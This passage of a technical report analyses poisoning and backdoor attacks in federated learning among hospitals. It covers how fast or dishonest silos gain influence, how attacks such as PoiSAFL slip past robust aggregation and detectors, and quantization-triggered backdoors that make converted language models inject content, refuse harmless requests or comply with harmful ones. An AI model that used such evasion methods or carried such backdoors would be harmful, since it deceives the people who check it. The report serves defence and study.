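If a malicious hospital sends updates $k$ times as often as each of nine honest ones, its share of all updates is $k/(k+9)$. That is 10% at equal speed, 25% at three times the speed and 40% at six times. At nine times the speed it supplies half, so the honest hospitals no longer supply a majority of updates even though they are nine of the ten participants.

For this reason, Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, measure an attacker's strength in asynchronous training by the share of malicious updates, $\lambda$, instead of the share of malicious participants. They analyse a median that weights each participant by the number of updates it has sent. Its robustness coefficient, which limits its error relative to the spread of honest updates, is

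$$c = \left(1+\frac{\lambda}{1-2\lambda}\right)^2$$

If one hospital in ten is malicious, $c$ is 1.27 when all the hospitals train at the same speed, the same as for the ordinary median, but it rises to 9 if the malicious hospital is six times as fast as the others.

Dahan and Levy favour these weights because a participant that has sent more updates has used more data. In their tests on images, the weighted rules were more accurate than the unweighted ones. But the attackers in that comparison were slower than average. They made up 8 of 17 participants (47%) and sent only 30% or 40% of the updates, so weighting by updates reduced their influence. It would increase the influence of a fast attacker, and one vote per silo would then be safer. The theory also assumes that all participants' data come from the same source. Among hospitals with different patients, weighting by speed would tilt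 the model towards the patients of the hospital with the best hardware.

Speed can matter in synchronous training too, if silos train until a deadline and the faster ones return larger updates. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, showed that FedAvg then settles on the wrong model even when everyone is honest. If silo $k$ has aggregation weight $p_k$ and takes $m_k$ steps, its effective weight is

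$$q_k = \frac{p_k m_k}{\sum_j p_j m_j}$$

Suppose ten hospitals hold equal amounts of data. Nine have time for 40 training steps, and the tenth, which has a newer processor, takes 100. The tenth hospital's aggregation weight is 10%, but its effective weight is 100/460, or 22%.

Their correction, FedNova, divides each update by the number of steps behind it and then multiplies by the average number of steps:

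$$\Delta = \Big(\sum_j p_j m_j\Big)\sum_k p_k\,\frac{\Delta_k}{m_k}$$

If every step raises a parameter by 0.001, the nine hospitals that run 40 steps return 0.04 and the tenth, which runs 100, returns 0.10. The correction rescales each update to the average of 46 steps, so all ten count as 0.046.

Wang and colleagues tested FedNova on CIFAR-10 photographs, divided very unevenly among 16 clients that took between 16 and 408 steps per round. After 100 rounds, accuracy was 66.3% with FedNova and 60.7% with FedAvg. When the clients also varied their number of passes from round to round, accuracy was 73.2% with FedNova and 64.2% with FedAvg. No client in these experiments was malicious. FedNova removes the unintended advantage an honest silo gains from taking more steps, but it does not limit an update that a malicious silo has deliberately enlarged.

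### Misstated work and misstated speed

FedNova relies on step counts that the server cannot check. Suppose the tenth hospital takes 100 steps but declares 10. The average declared number falls to 37, and the formula multiplies the hospital's update by 37/10 instead of 46/100. This makes the update eight times as large, so it accounts for about 53% of the combined change. If the hospital instead declares 1,000 steps, the average rises to 136 and the formula nearly triples everyone else's updates, which can make training overshoot.

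Under plain averaging, a malicious silo gains nothing by reporting a false step count, since it could send a larger update instead. A false count does help if the server limits the size of updates before correcting for step counts, because a small update can pass the limit and the correction then enlarges it. The server can prevent this by applying norm bounding after the correction, or by setting the number of steps itself instead of asking the silo for it.

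A silo's apparent speed is just as hard to verify. The server can time an update's arrival, but it doesn't know how much of that time the silo spent training. A malicious silo that skips honest training may respond faster than any honest member could. It may also train on an old version of the model after receiving a new one, so the server's record of which version it sent gives an update's staleness only if the silo is honest.

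### Cover from stale updates

Suppose the best value of a parameter is 1 at every hospital, and local training moves it a tenth of the remaining distance. If all hospitals start from 0.5, every honest one returns +0.05, and any other number is suspicious. If some start from an older version of the model, in which the parameter was 0, they return +0.10. Honest updates then differ by a factor of two even though the hospitals have identical data.

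This adds to the variation that different patients cause, so robust aggregation rules become even less precise. A server could reject the stalest updates, but it would lose the slow hospitals' contributions. If it accepts those updates, it must also accept a malicious update that differs from the rest by a similar amount.

### An attack on semi-asynchronous training

In *PoiSAFL*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) exploited this tolerance with an untargeted attack that keeps malicious updates within the range a server has to accept from honest but slow clients. They simulated 60 clients, 12 of them (20%) malicious. Honest clients needed between one and six units of time to train, and after each unit the server combined whatever updates had arrived. The attack ran for the last 50 rounds of training. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points, relative to the best accuracy without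 an attack.

| Defence | Clothing, similar data | Clothing, differing data | Traffic signs, differing data | CIFAR-10, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 58.8 | 65.8 | 17.4 | 56.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 36.2 | 22.3 | 18.6 | 31.5 |
| Norm bounding | 12.7 | 78.5 | 11.6 | 15.4 |
| FLARE | 22.9 | 29.4 | 15.4 | 21.6 |
| AFLGuard | 17.6 | 20.2 | 8.2 | 14.1 |
| LFR | 47.8 | 51.2 | 12.2 | 30.1 |
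| Efilter | 48.4 | 77.9 | 19.9 | 35.6 |
| Sageflow | 28.2 | 60.9 | 14.6 | 17.2 |

FLARE compares the models' internal representations. The last four defences use trusted data at the server. AFLGuard compares each update with one computed from those data, and LFR checks for updates that worsen predictions. Efilter removes models whose predictions are too uncertain, and Sageflow combines tests of error and uncertainty. AFLGuard performed best overall but still lost 8 to 20 points. When the attacker knew which type of defence the server used, the losses on clothing images with similar data rose to between 38 and 80 points.

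Six older attacks usually did far less damage than the new one. Under the median, with similar clothing images, the worst of them caused a loss of 7 points. But under FLARE, several older attacks did more harm than the new one on CIFAR-10, with losses of up to 46 points.

Some of the difference between the new attack and the old ones comes from how often the malicious clients submitted updates. In Pang and colleagues' attack they submitted in every round, while in the older attacks they kept to their own varied speeds and missed many rounds. An honest client that needs six time units to train contributes to one round in six. With training times spread evenly from one to six units, the 12 malicious clients supplied about 39% of all updates, nearly twice their share of the membership. To stop outdated updates from slowing learning, the usual weighting reduces an update's weight in proportion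 to its staleness, which would have raised the malicious clients' share to about half of the total weight because they were always on time.

Pang and colleagues tested maximum staleness values of 3, 6 and 9, and the attack did more damage at higher values. They attribute this to the wider spread of honest updates, which gives an attacker more room to hide. But slower honest clients also send fewer updates, so by the same arithmetic the malicious share of updates would have risen from about 29% to 39% and then 45%. The experiment does not separate the effect of this larger share from that of the wider spread.

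The comparisons with other schedules are narrower than the main tests. Pang and colleagues compared honest updates from a single round of synchronous training and found them much closer together than in semi-asynchronous training. They also ran two simple attacks under asynchronous training, with the slowest 20% of clients as attackers, and both did more harm under the semi-asynchronous schedule. However, all schedules ran for 150 rounds, and an asynchronous round uses only one update. If the clients had the same speeds as in the main experiments, the slow attackers would have sent about four updates during the 50 asynchronous rounds under attack and about 100 during the 50 semi-asynchronous ones. The result shows that a buffer gives slow attackers more opportunities per round, but it is weak evidence about fast attackers, whom the asynchronous schedule favours.

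The main lesson for a small federation is that an attacker can increase its share of updates by submitting in every round. If nine honest hospitals had the same range of speeds as the simulated clients, a malicious tenth hospital that did this would supply about 21% of all updates instead of 10%. Pang and colleagues did not test so few participants, and one such hospital could reduce accuracy less than 12 coordinated attackers did.

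### Filling in the missing updates

An asynchronous server normally has one new update at a time, so it has nothing to take a median of. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, get around this by estimating what the other clients would have sent. Their defence begins with a check on the client that has just reported. It compares the change in that client's update since last time with the change in the model it trained on:

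$$r_k = \frac{\lVert \Delta_k^{\text{new}}-\Delta_k^{\text{old}}\rVert}{\lVert w^{\text{new}}-w^{\text{old}}\rVert}$$

Honest updates should change gradually as the model changes, so a very high ratio $r_k$ is suspicious. The server accepts the update if $r_k$ is no higher than the 80th percentile of all ratios so far. It then uses past models and updates to estimate a current update for every other client, and takes the coordinate-wise median of the estimates and the new update. If it rejected the new update, it takes the median of the estimates alone.

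The next table gives the share of test images that the model misclassified when 20% of clients were malicious. The "worst error" columns cover five untargeted attacks, and the last column covers five backdoor attacks. Without a defence, at least one backdoor worked every time on each dataset.

| Images | Clients | SecureAFL, no attack | Worst error without a defence | Worst error with SecureAFL | Highest backdoor success with SecureAFL |
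|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 50 | 12% | 90% | 18% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 23% | 86% | 35% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 43% | 95% | 56% | 9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10 | 58% | 98% | 66% | 3% |

In another test, closer to cross-silo learning, ten clients represented ten companies developing self-driving cars, and two were malicious. The defended model's prediction error was 0.17 without an attack and at most 0.18 under each of four attacks, while an unprotected model's error reached 1.10. On clothing images, the defence remained stable when Gao and colleagues raised the maximum staleness from 5 to 50.

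All parts of the method seem necessary. Under an attack designed to adapt to the defence, error on clothing images rose from 18% to 90% if the server left out either the check or the estimates, and to 35% if it used an average instead of the median. The estimates are rough, and late in training they still differed from the true updates by 59% of the updates' length. Methods that use trusted data can do better in some cases. Zeno++, which needs 100 clean examples at the server, kept the error on CIFAR-10 to 32% under the adaptive attack, compared with 35% for this method.

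These results do not show whether the defence can stop a fast attacker. In each round of the simulation, the server picked a client at random and gave it a randomly chosen recent version of the model. Malicious clients therefore contributed no more often than honest ones, and their updates were just as stale. Each client counts once in the median however often it reports, which should limit how much an attacker gains from speed, but Gao and colleagues did not measure this. They also did not test the attack by Pang and colleagues, which they mention only in passing and list among the defences.

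The check has drawbacks even without an attacker. If the ratios stay about the same over time, roughly one honest update in five will exceed the 80th percentile, and the server will replace it with an estimate. The server must also store a history for each client. Storing three past differences per client took less than half a gigabyte in the experiments, but would take about 840 gigabytes for ten silos training all parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model at four bytes per number. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge a loss of privacy, because the server learns more from the estimates about how each client's training develops.

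### Weaker attacks in a more realistic simulation

Differences between participants can also hinder an attacker. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 clients with uneven data, unequal processors and unreliable connections, so slower devices made fewer passes over their data and some updates never reached the server. They tested six backdoor attacks under these conditions and under idealised ones, where clients had similar data and their devices and connections worked equally well. Between 1% and 10% of clients were malicious, and the server used FedAvg without a defence.

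Several attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets under idealised conditions, but results varied widely under the realistic ones. On hospital discharge records from Texas, one attack that targets rare inputs remained effective, while three others had much lower success rates. On shopping records, an attack that divides its trigger among several clients worked well at one share of malicious clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed at that share, so an operator would have noticed. Raising the share of malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. Several attacks still worked well on photographs, film reviews and news articles.

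Chen and colleagues judged each attack by its average success over the last tenth of training and by how much that success fluctuated. These measures are more reliable than success in the final round alone, when an unstable backdoor can happen to be at its peak. They would also suit a cross-silo federation.

The reassuring result transfers less well to cross-silo training. Chen and colleagues attribute it partly to random selection, since the server draws only 10 of the 100 clients in each round. If ten clients are malicious, a round includes one of them on average, the same proportion as one malicious hospital in ten. But about a third of rounds include none, and honest training can weaken a backdoor during those rounds. If only one client is malicious, nine rounds in ten are free of attack. Chen and colleagues calculate that 71 of the 100 clients would have to be malicious for a round to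 include at least four of them with 99% probability, whereas four malicious hospitals in a group of ten would be in every round if all ten always take part.

Chen and colleagues changed the data, devices and connections together between their two conditions, so the experiment does not show how much of the protection came from random selection. Uneven data and unequal processors are common among hospitals, so some of the instability might carry over to them. Lost connections are less likely to protect them, because silos rarely drop out. An attacker inside a well-equipped hospital is also unlikely to be hindered by a slow processor.

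### What a federation can choose

Waiting for every silo is the simplest protection, but it slows training. Each member then supplies one update per round, and all honest updates start from the same version of the model. In the example with two hospitals, waiting reduces the number of updates in 30 hours from 21 to 12, and the fast hospital is idle for three hours out of every five. A federation also needs a deadline, or one malicious or broken silo could hold up the rest indefinitely. If a slow but honest hospital often misses the deadline, the model learns less from its patients.

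Fixing the number of local steps prevents a fast silo from gaining extra influence within a round. The server might ask for 40 steps, which the slowest hospital can finish overnight. Wang and colleagues note that equal steps keep training aimed at the right model but can make it take considerably longer. With batches of 50, a hospital with 10,000 images would also use at most 2,000 of them in each round. The server still cannot confirm that a silo took the requested number of steps, so it needs norm bounding as well. A hospital whose hardware cannot train the whole model needs a different arrangement.

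If waiting slows training too much, the server can cap each silo's share of the updates. Suppose a malicious hospital works six times as fast as each of nine honest ones. If the server uses at most two of its updates for every one from each of the others, the malicious hospital's share falls from 40% to 18%. The server can instead keep only the latest update from each silo and weight them equally, so that extra updates replace earlier ones instead of adding to them. Pang and colleagues suggest a related measure, in which the server randomly selects from the updates at each level of staleness. They did not test it, and they warn that it could lower accuracy considerably when nobody is attacking.

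A cap limits a malicious silo's influence, but stale updates can still make its poisoned updates harder to detect. If ten hospitals can all train overnight, it is therefore better to wait for all of them. Caps make more sense when the slowest member needs days for work that the others finish in hours.

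## What changes when some silos can train only part of the model?

When weak hardware limits some silos to training part of the model, fewer silos train the other part, so a malicious silo among them has more influence over that part. If only two silos train a layer and one of them is malicious, the server cannot tell from their updates which one is honest.

### Cutting a smaller model out of the full one

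A layer of a neural network consists of units called channels, and most parameters connect a channel in one layer to a channel in the next. *HeteroFL* (Diao, Tarokh and Ding, 2020) lets participants with weak hardware train a narrower network that keeps only the first channels of each layer. A half-width network has about a quarter of the parameters, because it keeps half the channels in each layer and only the connections between them.

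Suppose three of ten hospitals can train the full width, three can train half and four can train a quarter. A layer with four incoming and four outgoing channels has 16 connections. The quarter-width hospitals train one of them, the half-width hospitals four and the full-width hospitals all 16. The server averages each parameter over the silos that trained it:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{k\in C_j}\Delta_{kj}$$

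Here $C_j$ is the set of silos that train parameter $j$. One connection is averaged over ten hospitals, three connections over six hospitals, and the other 12 over three hospitals. The three best-equipped hospitals therefore determine three quarters of the layer's connections by themselves.

The method helps weak participants considerably. Diao and colleagues simulated 100 clients with similar data from CIFAR-10. When every client could train only a network with a sixteenth of the channels, accuracy was 77.1%. When about half could train the full network, accuracy rose to 90.3%, close to the 92.0% reached when all could.

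*FjORD* (Horváth, Leontiadis and colleagues, 2021) uses the same nested networks but weights each participant by its amount of data. *FedRolex* (Alam, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shifts the selected channels every round. With five channels, a to e, a participant that can train three might get c, d and e in one round and d, e and a in the next. Over time the participant trains every part of the network, and the server's model can be larger than any participant could train alone.

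### Ten contributors for one parameter, three for another

Robust aggregation rules need an honest majority among the silos that contribute, as *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) states for rounds in which only some clients take part. When silos train sub-models, each group of parameters needs an honest majority among the silos that train it. The next table is derived from the averaging formula and the usual conditions for the median and Krum, not from experiments.

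| Connections (of 16) | Hospitals that train them | Weight of one malicious full-width hospital | Malicious hospitals the median can withstand | Malicious hospitals Krum can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 17% | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 3 | 33% | 1 | 0 |

The median protects a parameter only weakly when just three hospitals train it. In the earlier example with ten hospitals, the malicious one could move the median only between 0.095 and 0.105. If the only other hospitals training the parameter are the honest ones that sent 0.06 and 0.14, the malicious hospital can set the median to any value between those two, a range eight times as wide. The trimmed mean gives the same result, because dropping the highest and lowest of three values leaves the median.

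When only two hospitals train a group of parameters, the median of their updates equals the average, so it gives no more protection than averaging. Norm bounding still limits how far a malicious hospital can move those parameters in one round. If the server applies the bound to that group separately, the limit is half the threshold.

Weighting updates by declared data makes the problem worse. A malicious hospital that declares 6,000 X-rays when the others declare 1,000 each has 40% of the weight in the parts of the model that all ten hospitals train, but 75% in parts that only it and two others train. A silo can also misstate its capacity. Diao and colleagues have participants report their capabilities to the server, so a malicious silo could claim to handle the full network to join the smallest group. It could then send an update for the large layers without having trained them.

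The server might fill the missing values with zeros to restore ten contributors. The median would then be zero for 12 of the 16 connections whatever the full-width hospitals sent, and the weights of those connections would never change. Under Krum, the full-width hospitals would look like outliers because the narrow hospitals' updates would match exactly wherever the server had filled in zeros.

Comparing silos only on the parameters they share would be safer, but a check of the part that all ten train would miss poisoning confined to the large layers. Trusted data at the server can help with those layers if the server can train the full network. However, standard FLTrust divides by the sum of the trust scores, so if only one silo contributes to a group of parameters, any positive score gives that silo full weight.

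### Honest silos that looked malicious

Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour tested ten clients with the same three widths as in the hospital example. In *FedReason* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 5.5 examines the clients' models every ten rounds and writes the program that combines them. It can test a few candidate programs on 500 labelled images at the server.

In one run on CIFAR-10, the language model wrongly classified two honest half-width clients as label poisoners. They had no images from one of the ten categories, so training made their models less likely to predict it. The program excluded them in 36 of the last 40 rounds, and the half-width network finished with 53.8% accuracy, compared with 79.1% in the other run. The server's tests did not reveal the loss because they covered only the full-width network, whose accuracy on the missing category had improved. Ruzbahani and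 colleagues recommend testing every width that participants will use.

In a run on the harder CIFAR-100 photographs, another program reduced a client's weight when its update pointed away from the others. It cut the weight of each of the three full-width clients to about 2%, although there was again no attacker. The language model detected the mistake and replaced the rule. This supports the concern that comparing updates across widths can lead to clients with better hardware being treated as attackers.

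Ruzbahani and colleagues tested malicious clients only when all ten clients trained the full network. Three clients reversed their updates and tripled their size. Accuracy fell from 87% to 10% with plain averaging. The robust rules median (57%), Krum (52%) and trimmed mean (51%) did only moderately well, while FLTrust reached 86%. These losses are a reason for concern about the large layers, where one malicious silo among three contributors would be a similar proportion. They can't be used to estimate the overall damage, because the smaller groups of parameters would still have a larger number of honest contributors.

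Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, tested poisoning among clients with different models. Their ten clients used two types of neural network and shared only small add-ons to the first and last layers. The server padded the add-ons to a common size and averaged each entry over the clients that had it. Two of the ten clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data, the lowest accuracy across six attacks was 38% with the median, 35% with the trimmed mean and 33% with Krum.

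Horus, the paper's own defence, kept it at 46%. Horus scores the add-ons by their mathematical structure and excludes clients whose score exceeds a threshold, for example the 95th percentile. With ten clients, that threshold excludes at most one per round, so at least one of the two malicious updates reaches the next step. That step weights updates by their agreement with the previous direction of training. The experiment shows that standard robust rules perform poorly when models differ, but it does not show how much of the loss comes from having few contributors per parameter.

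### Adapters of different sizes

A LoRA adapter changes a matrix of the language model by adding the product of two thin matrices, $BA$. The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. *Towards Federated Low-Rank Adaptation of Language Models with Rank Heterogeneity* (2024) gives a typical rank of 16 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which means training 0.78% as many numbers as the full matrix contains.

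A hospital with weak hardware can use a lower rank but loses some accuracy. In *Preventing Rank Collapse in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation with Client Heterogeneity*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 centrally on mathematics problems. Raising the rank from 8 to 256 increased the update size from 13 to 416 megabytes and accuracy from 70.3% to 74.1%.

Mixed ranks, like mixed widths, leave parts of the model to small groups of silos. If three of ten hospitals train the higher ranks and the server divides by ten, their average contribution shrinks to 30% of its size. If local training does not restore what was lost, 9% remains after two rounds and 2.7% after three. Wu, Hu and colleagues call this rank collapse. They correct it by dividing each part by the number of silos that trained it, and *FediLoRA* (2025) uses a similar correction.

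In an example with three clients of different ranks, each client has a weight of 1/3 in the part they all train, two have 1/2 each in the next part, and one alone determines the last. The correction therefore makes the adapter more useful but also gives a malicious silo more influence over the parts that few silos train. If three of ten silos train the higher ranks and one of them is malicious, its weight there rises from a tenth to a third. The old average offered limited protection anyway, because a malicious silo could enlarge its update to offset the dilution.

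*Heterogeneous LoRA for Federated Fine-tuning of On-Device Foundation Models* (Cho, Liu and colleagues, 2024) weights each adapter by the norm of the product $BA$, on the ground that larger updates carry more information. If nine honest silos send products of norm 1 and a malicious one sends a product of norm 9, the malicious silo gets 9/18, or 50%, of the weight instead of the 10% it would get under equal weighting. The method also lets participants choose their own rank. A federation that fears poisoning should fix the ranks itself and limit the norms before it computes any weights, though both features are reasonable when all participants are honest.

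Some methods avoid averaging the thin matrices. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) describes one that stacks the participants' matrices, so the server has no matching entries from which to take a median. The server could instead multiply out each $BA$ and take the median over ten of the products, which all have the same size. But that median would tend to discard whatever only the three high-rank hospitals had learned.

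### Lower precision

Weak hardware can also work with less precise numbers (quantization). An 8-bit number takes a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit one, and *Quantization in Federated Learning* (Ikram, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes savings in communication and local computing. *Privacy-Preserving Quantized Federated Learning with Diverse Precision* (2025) lets groups of devices with different precision take part in the same round. *FedHQ* (2025) chooses for each participant whether to convert the numbers after training or simulate low precision during training. Simulating low precision during training protects accuracy better but takes more computing.

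A common form of quantization with $b$ bits rounds each number to the nearest multiple of a step $s$:

$$Q(w) = s\cdot\operatorname{round}(w/s), \qquad s=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

With four bits and a largest value of 0.7, the rounding step is 0.1. Two honest hospitals with changes of 0.04 and 0.06 would send 0 and 0.1. Every hospital still contributes to every parameter, so a malicious one keeps its 10% weight. But the coarser rounding makes honest updates differ more, which lets the malicious hospital shift the result further when the server takes the median.

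### When the converted model behaves differently

A hospital may also convert the finished model to lower precision so that it runs on older computers. Rounding to the nearest 0.1, for example, turns parameters of 0.149 and 0.151 into 0.1 and 0.2. Small shifts in many of a network's millions of parameters can change its answers.

An attacker can exploit this with a model that behaves well at full precision and turns harmful only after conversion to lower precision, as *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes. *ReQOR* (2026) considers language models that, once converted, insert the attacker's content into their answers, refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. The conversion itself triggers the change, so no special input is needed.

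*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) compared an ordinary backdoor with one trained to work only after the model is converted to lower precision. At 32 bits, both image models had about 83% accuracy on clean images, and the ordinary backdoor succeeded on 94.9% of triggered images. At 8 bits, both backdoors succeeded on more than 90%.

In this type of attack, one party prepares the whole model. A single silo in a federation would find that harder, because the other silos' updates also change the parameters and how they round. It would have more control over layers that few other silos train. A compromised supplier of the starting model may be a greater danger in federated fine-tuning, because honest training with LoRA leaves the supplied parameters unchanged.

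Ordinary backdoors can also survive conversion, and may then be harder to detect. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, ran five detection methods on backdoored image models. The detection rate fell from 20% at 32 bits to zero at 8 bits, where the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. Most of the methods had already failed at full precision, which matters as much as the drop. At 4 bits, Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest image change that forces a given answer, still found the backdoor in a traffic-sign model but missed it in a CIFAR-10 model.

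A federation should therefore test every version that a member will run. Three widths at two levels of precision make six models, and each needs its own accuracy and backdoor tests. The federation should also give the original and converted models the same inputs and investigate cases where their answers differ. This could reveal a converted language model that refuses harmless requests, but it would miss a backdoor whose trigger is not in the test inputs. Testing only the full model would leave the greatest risk with the hospitals with the weakest hardware, because they use the narrow or converted versions.

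### Getting more contributors for each parameter

The most direct remedy is to require a minimum number of silos for each group of parameters. The median needs at least three contributors to withstand one malicious silo, and Krum needs at least five. In the ten-hospital example, a minimum of five would remove the outer channels of the large layers and leave the half-width network, which has six contributors. In experiments by Diao and colleagues where every client could train the chosen width, halving that width lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.0% to 89.8%. The loss could be larger on a harder task. If the federation can afford better hardware for two more hospitals, it can keep the full network with five contributors, each weighted 20%.

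Requiring a minimum number of silos to train each parameter also protects privacy. *Secure Federated Submodel Learning* (2019) points out that secure aggregation fails when only one participant trains a parameter, because the sum the server sees is then that participant's own update.

Rotating the sub-models spreads the risk but does not remove it. If all the selections in the example start at the same channel and move together, a given channel has ten contributors in a quarter of the rounds, six in another quarter and three in the remaining half. A malicious full-width hospital would have an average weight of 23% on that channel. If the weak hospitals' selections started at different channels, the rounds with three contributors would have more on average, but some channels could still have only three.

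The server could also keep each silo's last update for the parts it is not currently training. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) does this for clients that miss a round, so that malicious clients never form a majority by chance. With rotating sub-models, this could give every part ten contributors, though some updates would be several rounds old and would therefore differ more.

*Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) derives a further benefit of random selection. If each client sends a random quarter of its parameters, the expected energy of a malicious client's noise falls to a quarter. But the derivation assumes that the noise does not depend on which parameters the client sends, and a deliberate attacker could tailor its changes to those parameters. Honest clients also contribute less per round.

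Rotation can make the narrow networks too inaccurate to use on their own. In experiments by Ruzbahani and colleagues, *FedRolex* produced the best full-width network on CIFAR-10, with 77.3% accuracy, but its quarter-width network reached only 26.1%. With *HeteroFL*, the full-width network reached 75.4% and the quarter-width one 73.2%. A federation should use rotation only if every hospital can run the full network after training, even if some cannot train it.

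Exchanging predictions instead of parameters avoids the small groups. Each hospital trains whatever model its hardware allows and predicts the diagnosis for the same set of shared X-rays. The server combines the predictions and trains a model on the results. Because all ten hospitals predict a diagnosis for every X-ray, the server can take a median or majority vote over ten predictions, only one of which comes from a malicious hospital if there is one.

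Alam and colleagues list the method's drawbacks. It usually needs public data, and its accuracy depends on how much there is and how closely it resembles the participants' own. The server also has to see each participant's predictions or model, which rules out secure aggregation. Their objection that this lack of secure aggregation leaves such methods open to backdoors is weak, because secure aggregation would make a malicious contribution harder to find. A more serious drawback for hospitals is that a majority vote can overrule the one member that recognises a rare disease.

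## What should a federation monitor and record?

A federation should check every silo before, during and after each round, and keep a signed record so that investigators can later work out who sent what. Even good checks will sometimes flag an honest hospital, so the federation should investigate each alarm before excluding anyone.

### Checks from login to release

The table lists the main checks in the order in which a federation would run them.

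| Stage | Check | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a round | Credential and signature | An outsider, or a thief with a revoked key | Anyone who controls a member's valid key |
| Before a round | Version and settings of the training program | A forgotten upgrade or wrong setting | An altered program that reports the approved version, or a supplier's flaw in that version |
| Before a round | Declared amount of data | A sudden jump | A plausible overstatement from the first round on |
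| During a round | Size of the update | An attacker who enlarges updates | Small pushes in the same direction every round |
| During a round | Direction compared with other silos | Reversed or random updates | Updates within the honest range, or a supplier that affects most silos alike |
| During a round | Consistency over time | An intruder or dishonest employee who starts midway | A silo that was malicious from the start |
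| After a round | Accuracy at each silo | General damage, or harm to one hospital's patients | A backdoor, and the source of the harm |
| After a round | Backdoor scan | Some simple triggers | Natural or unusual triggers, and who planted them |
| Before release | Independent test of every version | Faults that occur in the test cases | Rare faults and unknown triggers |

The server can check software by asking each hospital for a hash of its training program and settings. A mismatch usually means the hospital missed an upgrade. But a hospital that has altered its program can still report the approved hash, and if a supplier has corrupted the approved program, all ten hashes will match.

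The server can compare the amount of data a hospital declares with the figure it gave when it joined, or with the number of X-rays it reports to a health authority. The hospital should explain a jump from 1,000 to 6,000 X-rays in one round. A hospital that has overstated its data by 30% since the first round will probably pass these checks.

In a federation of ten hospitals, the server can store each update's norm and its cosine with the average of the other nine. Over 100 rounds, that makes 2,000 numbers, so storage is no obstacle. The server can then compare each hospital's updates with its earlier ones, which is easy when every member is identified. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes a detector that combines seven kinds of evidence about each client. The detector needs stable identifiers but no trusted data at the server. *FLTracer* (2023) compares updates across clients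 and rounds, and is meant to identify the attacker, the time of the attack and the part of the model it changed.

A client's consistency over time can be a poor guide to whether it is malicious. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested FLDetector, which flags clients whose updates do not fit their earlier ones, on 100 simulated clients, 20 of them malicious. Against one backdoor attack, it flagged 3 of the 80 honest clients and missed one malicious client on handwritten digits, but flagged 43 honest clients and missed 17 malicious ones on CIFAR-10 photographs. Against an attack designed to get past such defences, it flagged all 80 honest clients and missed all 20 malicious ones on both datasets. Jia and colleagues add that FLDetector cannot detect data poisoning even in principle, because a client that trains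 correctly on false labels still follows the protocol.

After the round, each hospital can test the new model on records it kept out of training. The federation should look at the ten results separately, since an average can hide a failure at the children's hospital. If accuracy falls, the server can compute ten alternative averages, each leaving out one hospital, and have the members test them all. If accuracy recovers only when the tenth hospital is left out, its update is the likely cause, though that hospital may be honest and have unusual patients. A malicious hospital can also misreport its test results.

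Automatic scans miss many backdoors, so the federation should also group its test images by scanner make, hospital and patient age, and check whether the model fails on any group. This could expose a backdoor with a natural trigger, such as one make of scanner.

The final test before release needs data from outside the training sets. If the federation has clean data equal to 1% to 4% of its training data, as Fenaux and colleagues suggest, the ten hospitals would have 100 to 400 test images. An accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points on 100 images and 1.5 points on 400. Such a test would detect a collapse in accuracy but could easily miss a loss of two points.

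### Ten false accusations in 100 rounds

Suppose the server tests every update and wrongly flags an honest one 1% of the time. Ten honest silos over 100 rounds make 1,000 tests, which would produce about ten false alarms on average. If the errors are independent, about six of the ten silos would be flagged at least once on average, and the chance that none would be flagged is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

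Running more tests produces more false alarms. If each of seven kinds of evidence could trigger an alarm by itself at the same error rate, the expected number of false alarms would be 70. A malicious hospital that attacks in only a few rounds is also hard to identify. If it attacks five times and the server detects four of the attacks, there will be four true alarms against it and about nine false ones against the other hospitals.

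Repeated evidence helps a great deal when errors are independent. Suppose the server divides training into blocks of ten rounds and accuses a hospital only after three alarms in one block. If each test has false-alarm probability $p$, the chance of an accusation in a block is

$$P = 1-\sum_{i=0}^{2}\binom{10}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{10-i}$$

At $p = 0.01$, the chance of falsely accusing an honest silo in a given block is about 0.00011. With ten hospitals and ten blocks per run, that amounts to one false accusation in roughly 90 complete training runs. A malicious silo that triggers an alarm in half of its rounds has a 95% chance of being accused within a block. One that triggers an alarm in a fifth of its rounds has a 32% chance per block, so catching it will usually take more than one block.

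Data heterogeneity undermines this calculation, because the patients who made a hospital's last update unusual will make the next one unusual too. Suppose the children's hospital triggers a false alarm in 10% of its rounds and the other nine hospitals never do. The average false-alarm rate is still 1% and the expected total is still ten, but all the false alarms now come from the children's hospital. The chance that it triggers three in some block is 52%, compared with about 1% for the whole federation when the errors were independent and evenly spread.

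A wrongful exclusion also harms the model, so *FedSurrogate* (2026) makes a low false-positive rate one of its main goals. Gradually reducing a suspect's influence is milder than excluding it. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) gives each client a reputation that builds up over many rounds and affects the weight of its updates. But a children's hospital could keep losing reputation because its updates look unusual, and they would continue to look unusual as the model learned less from its patients.

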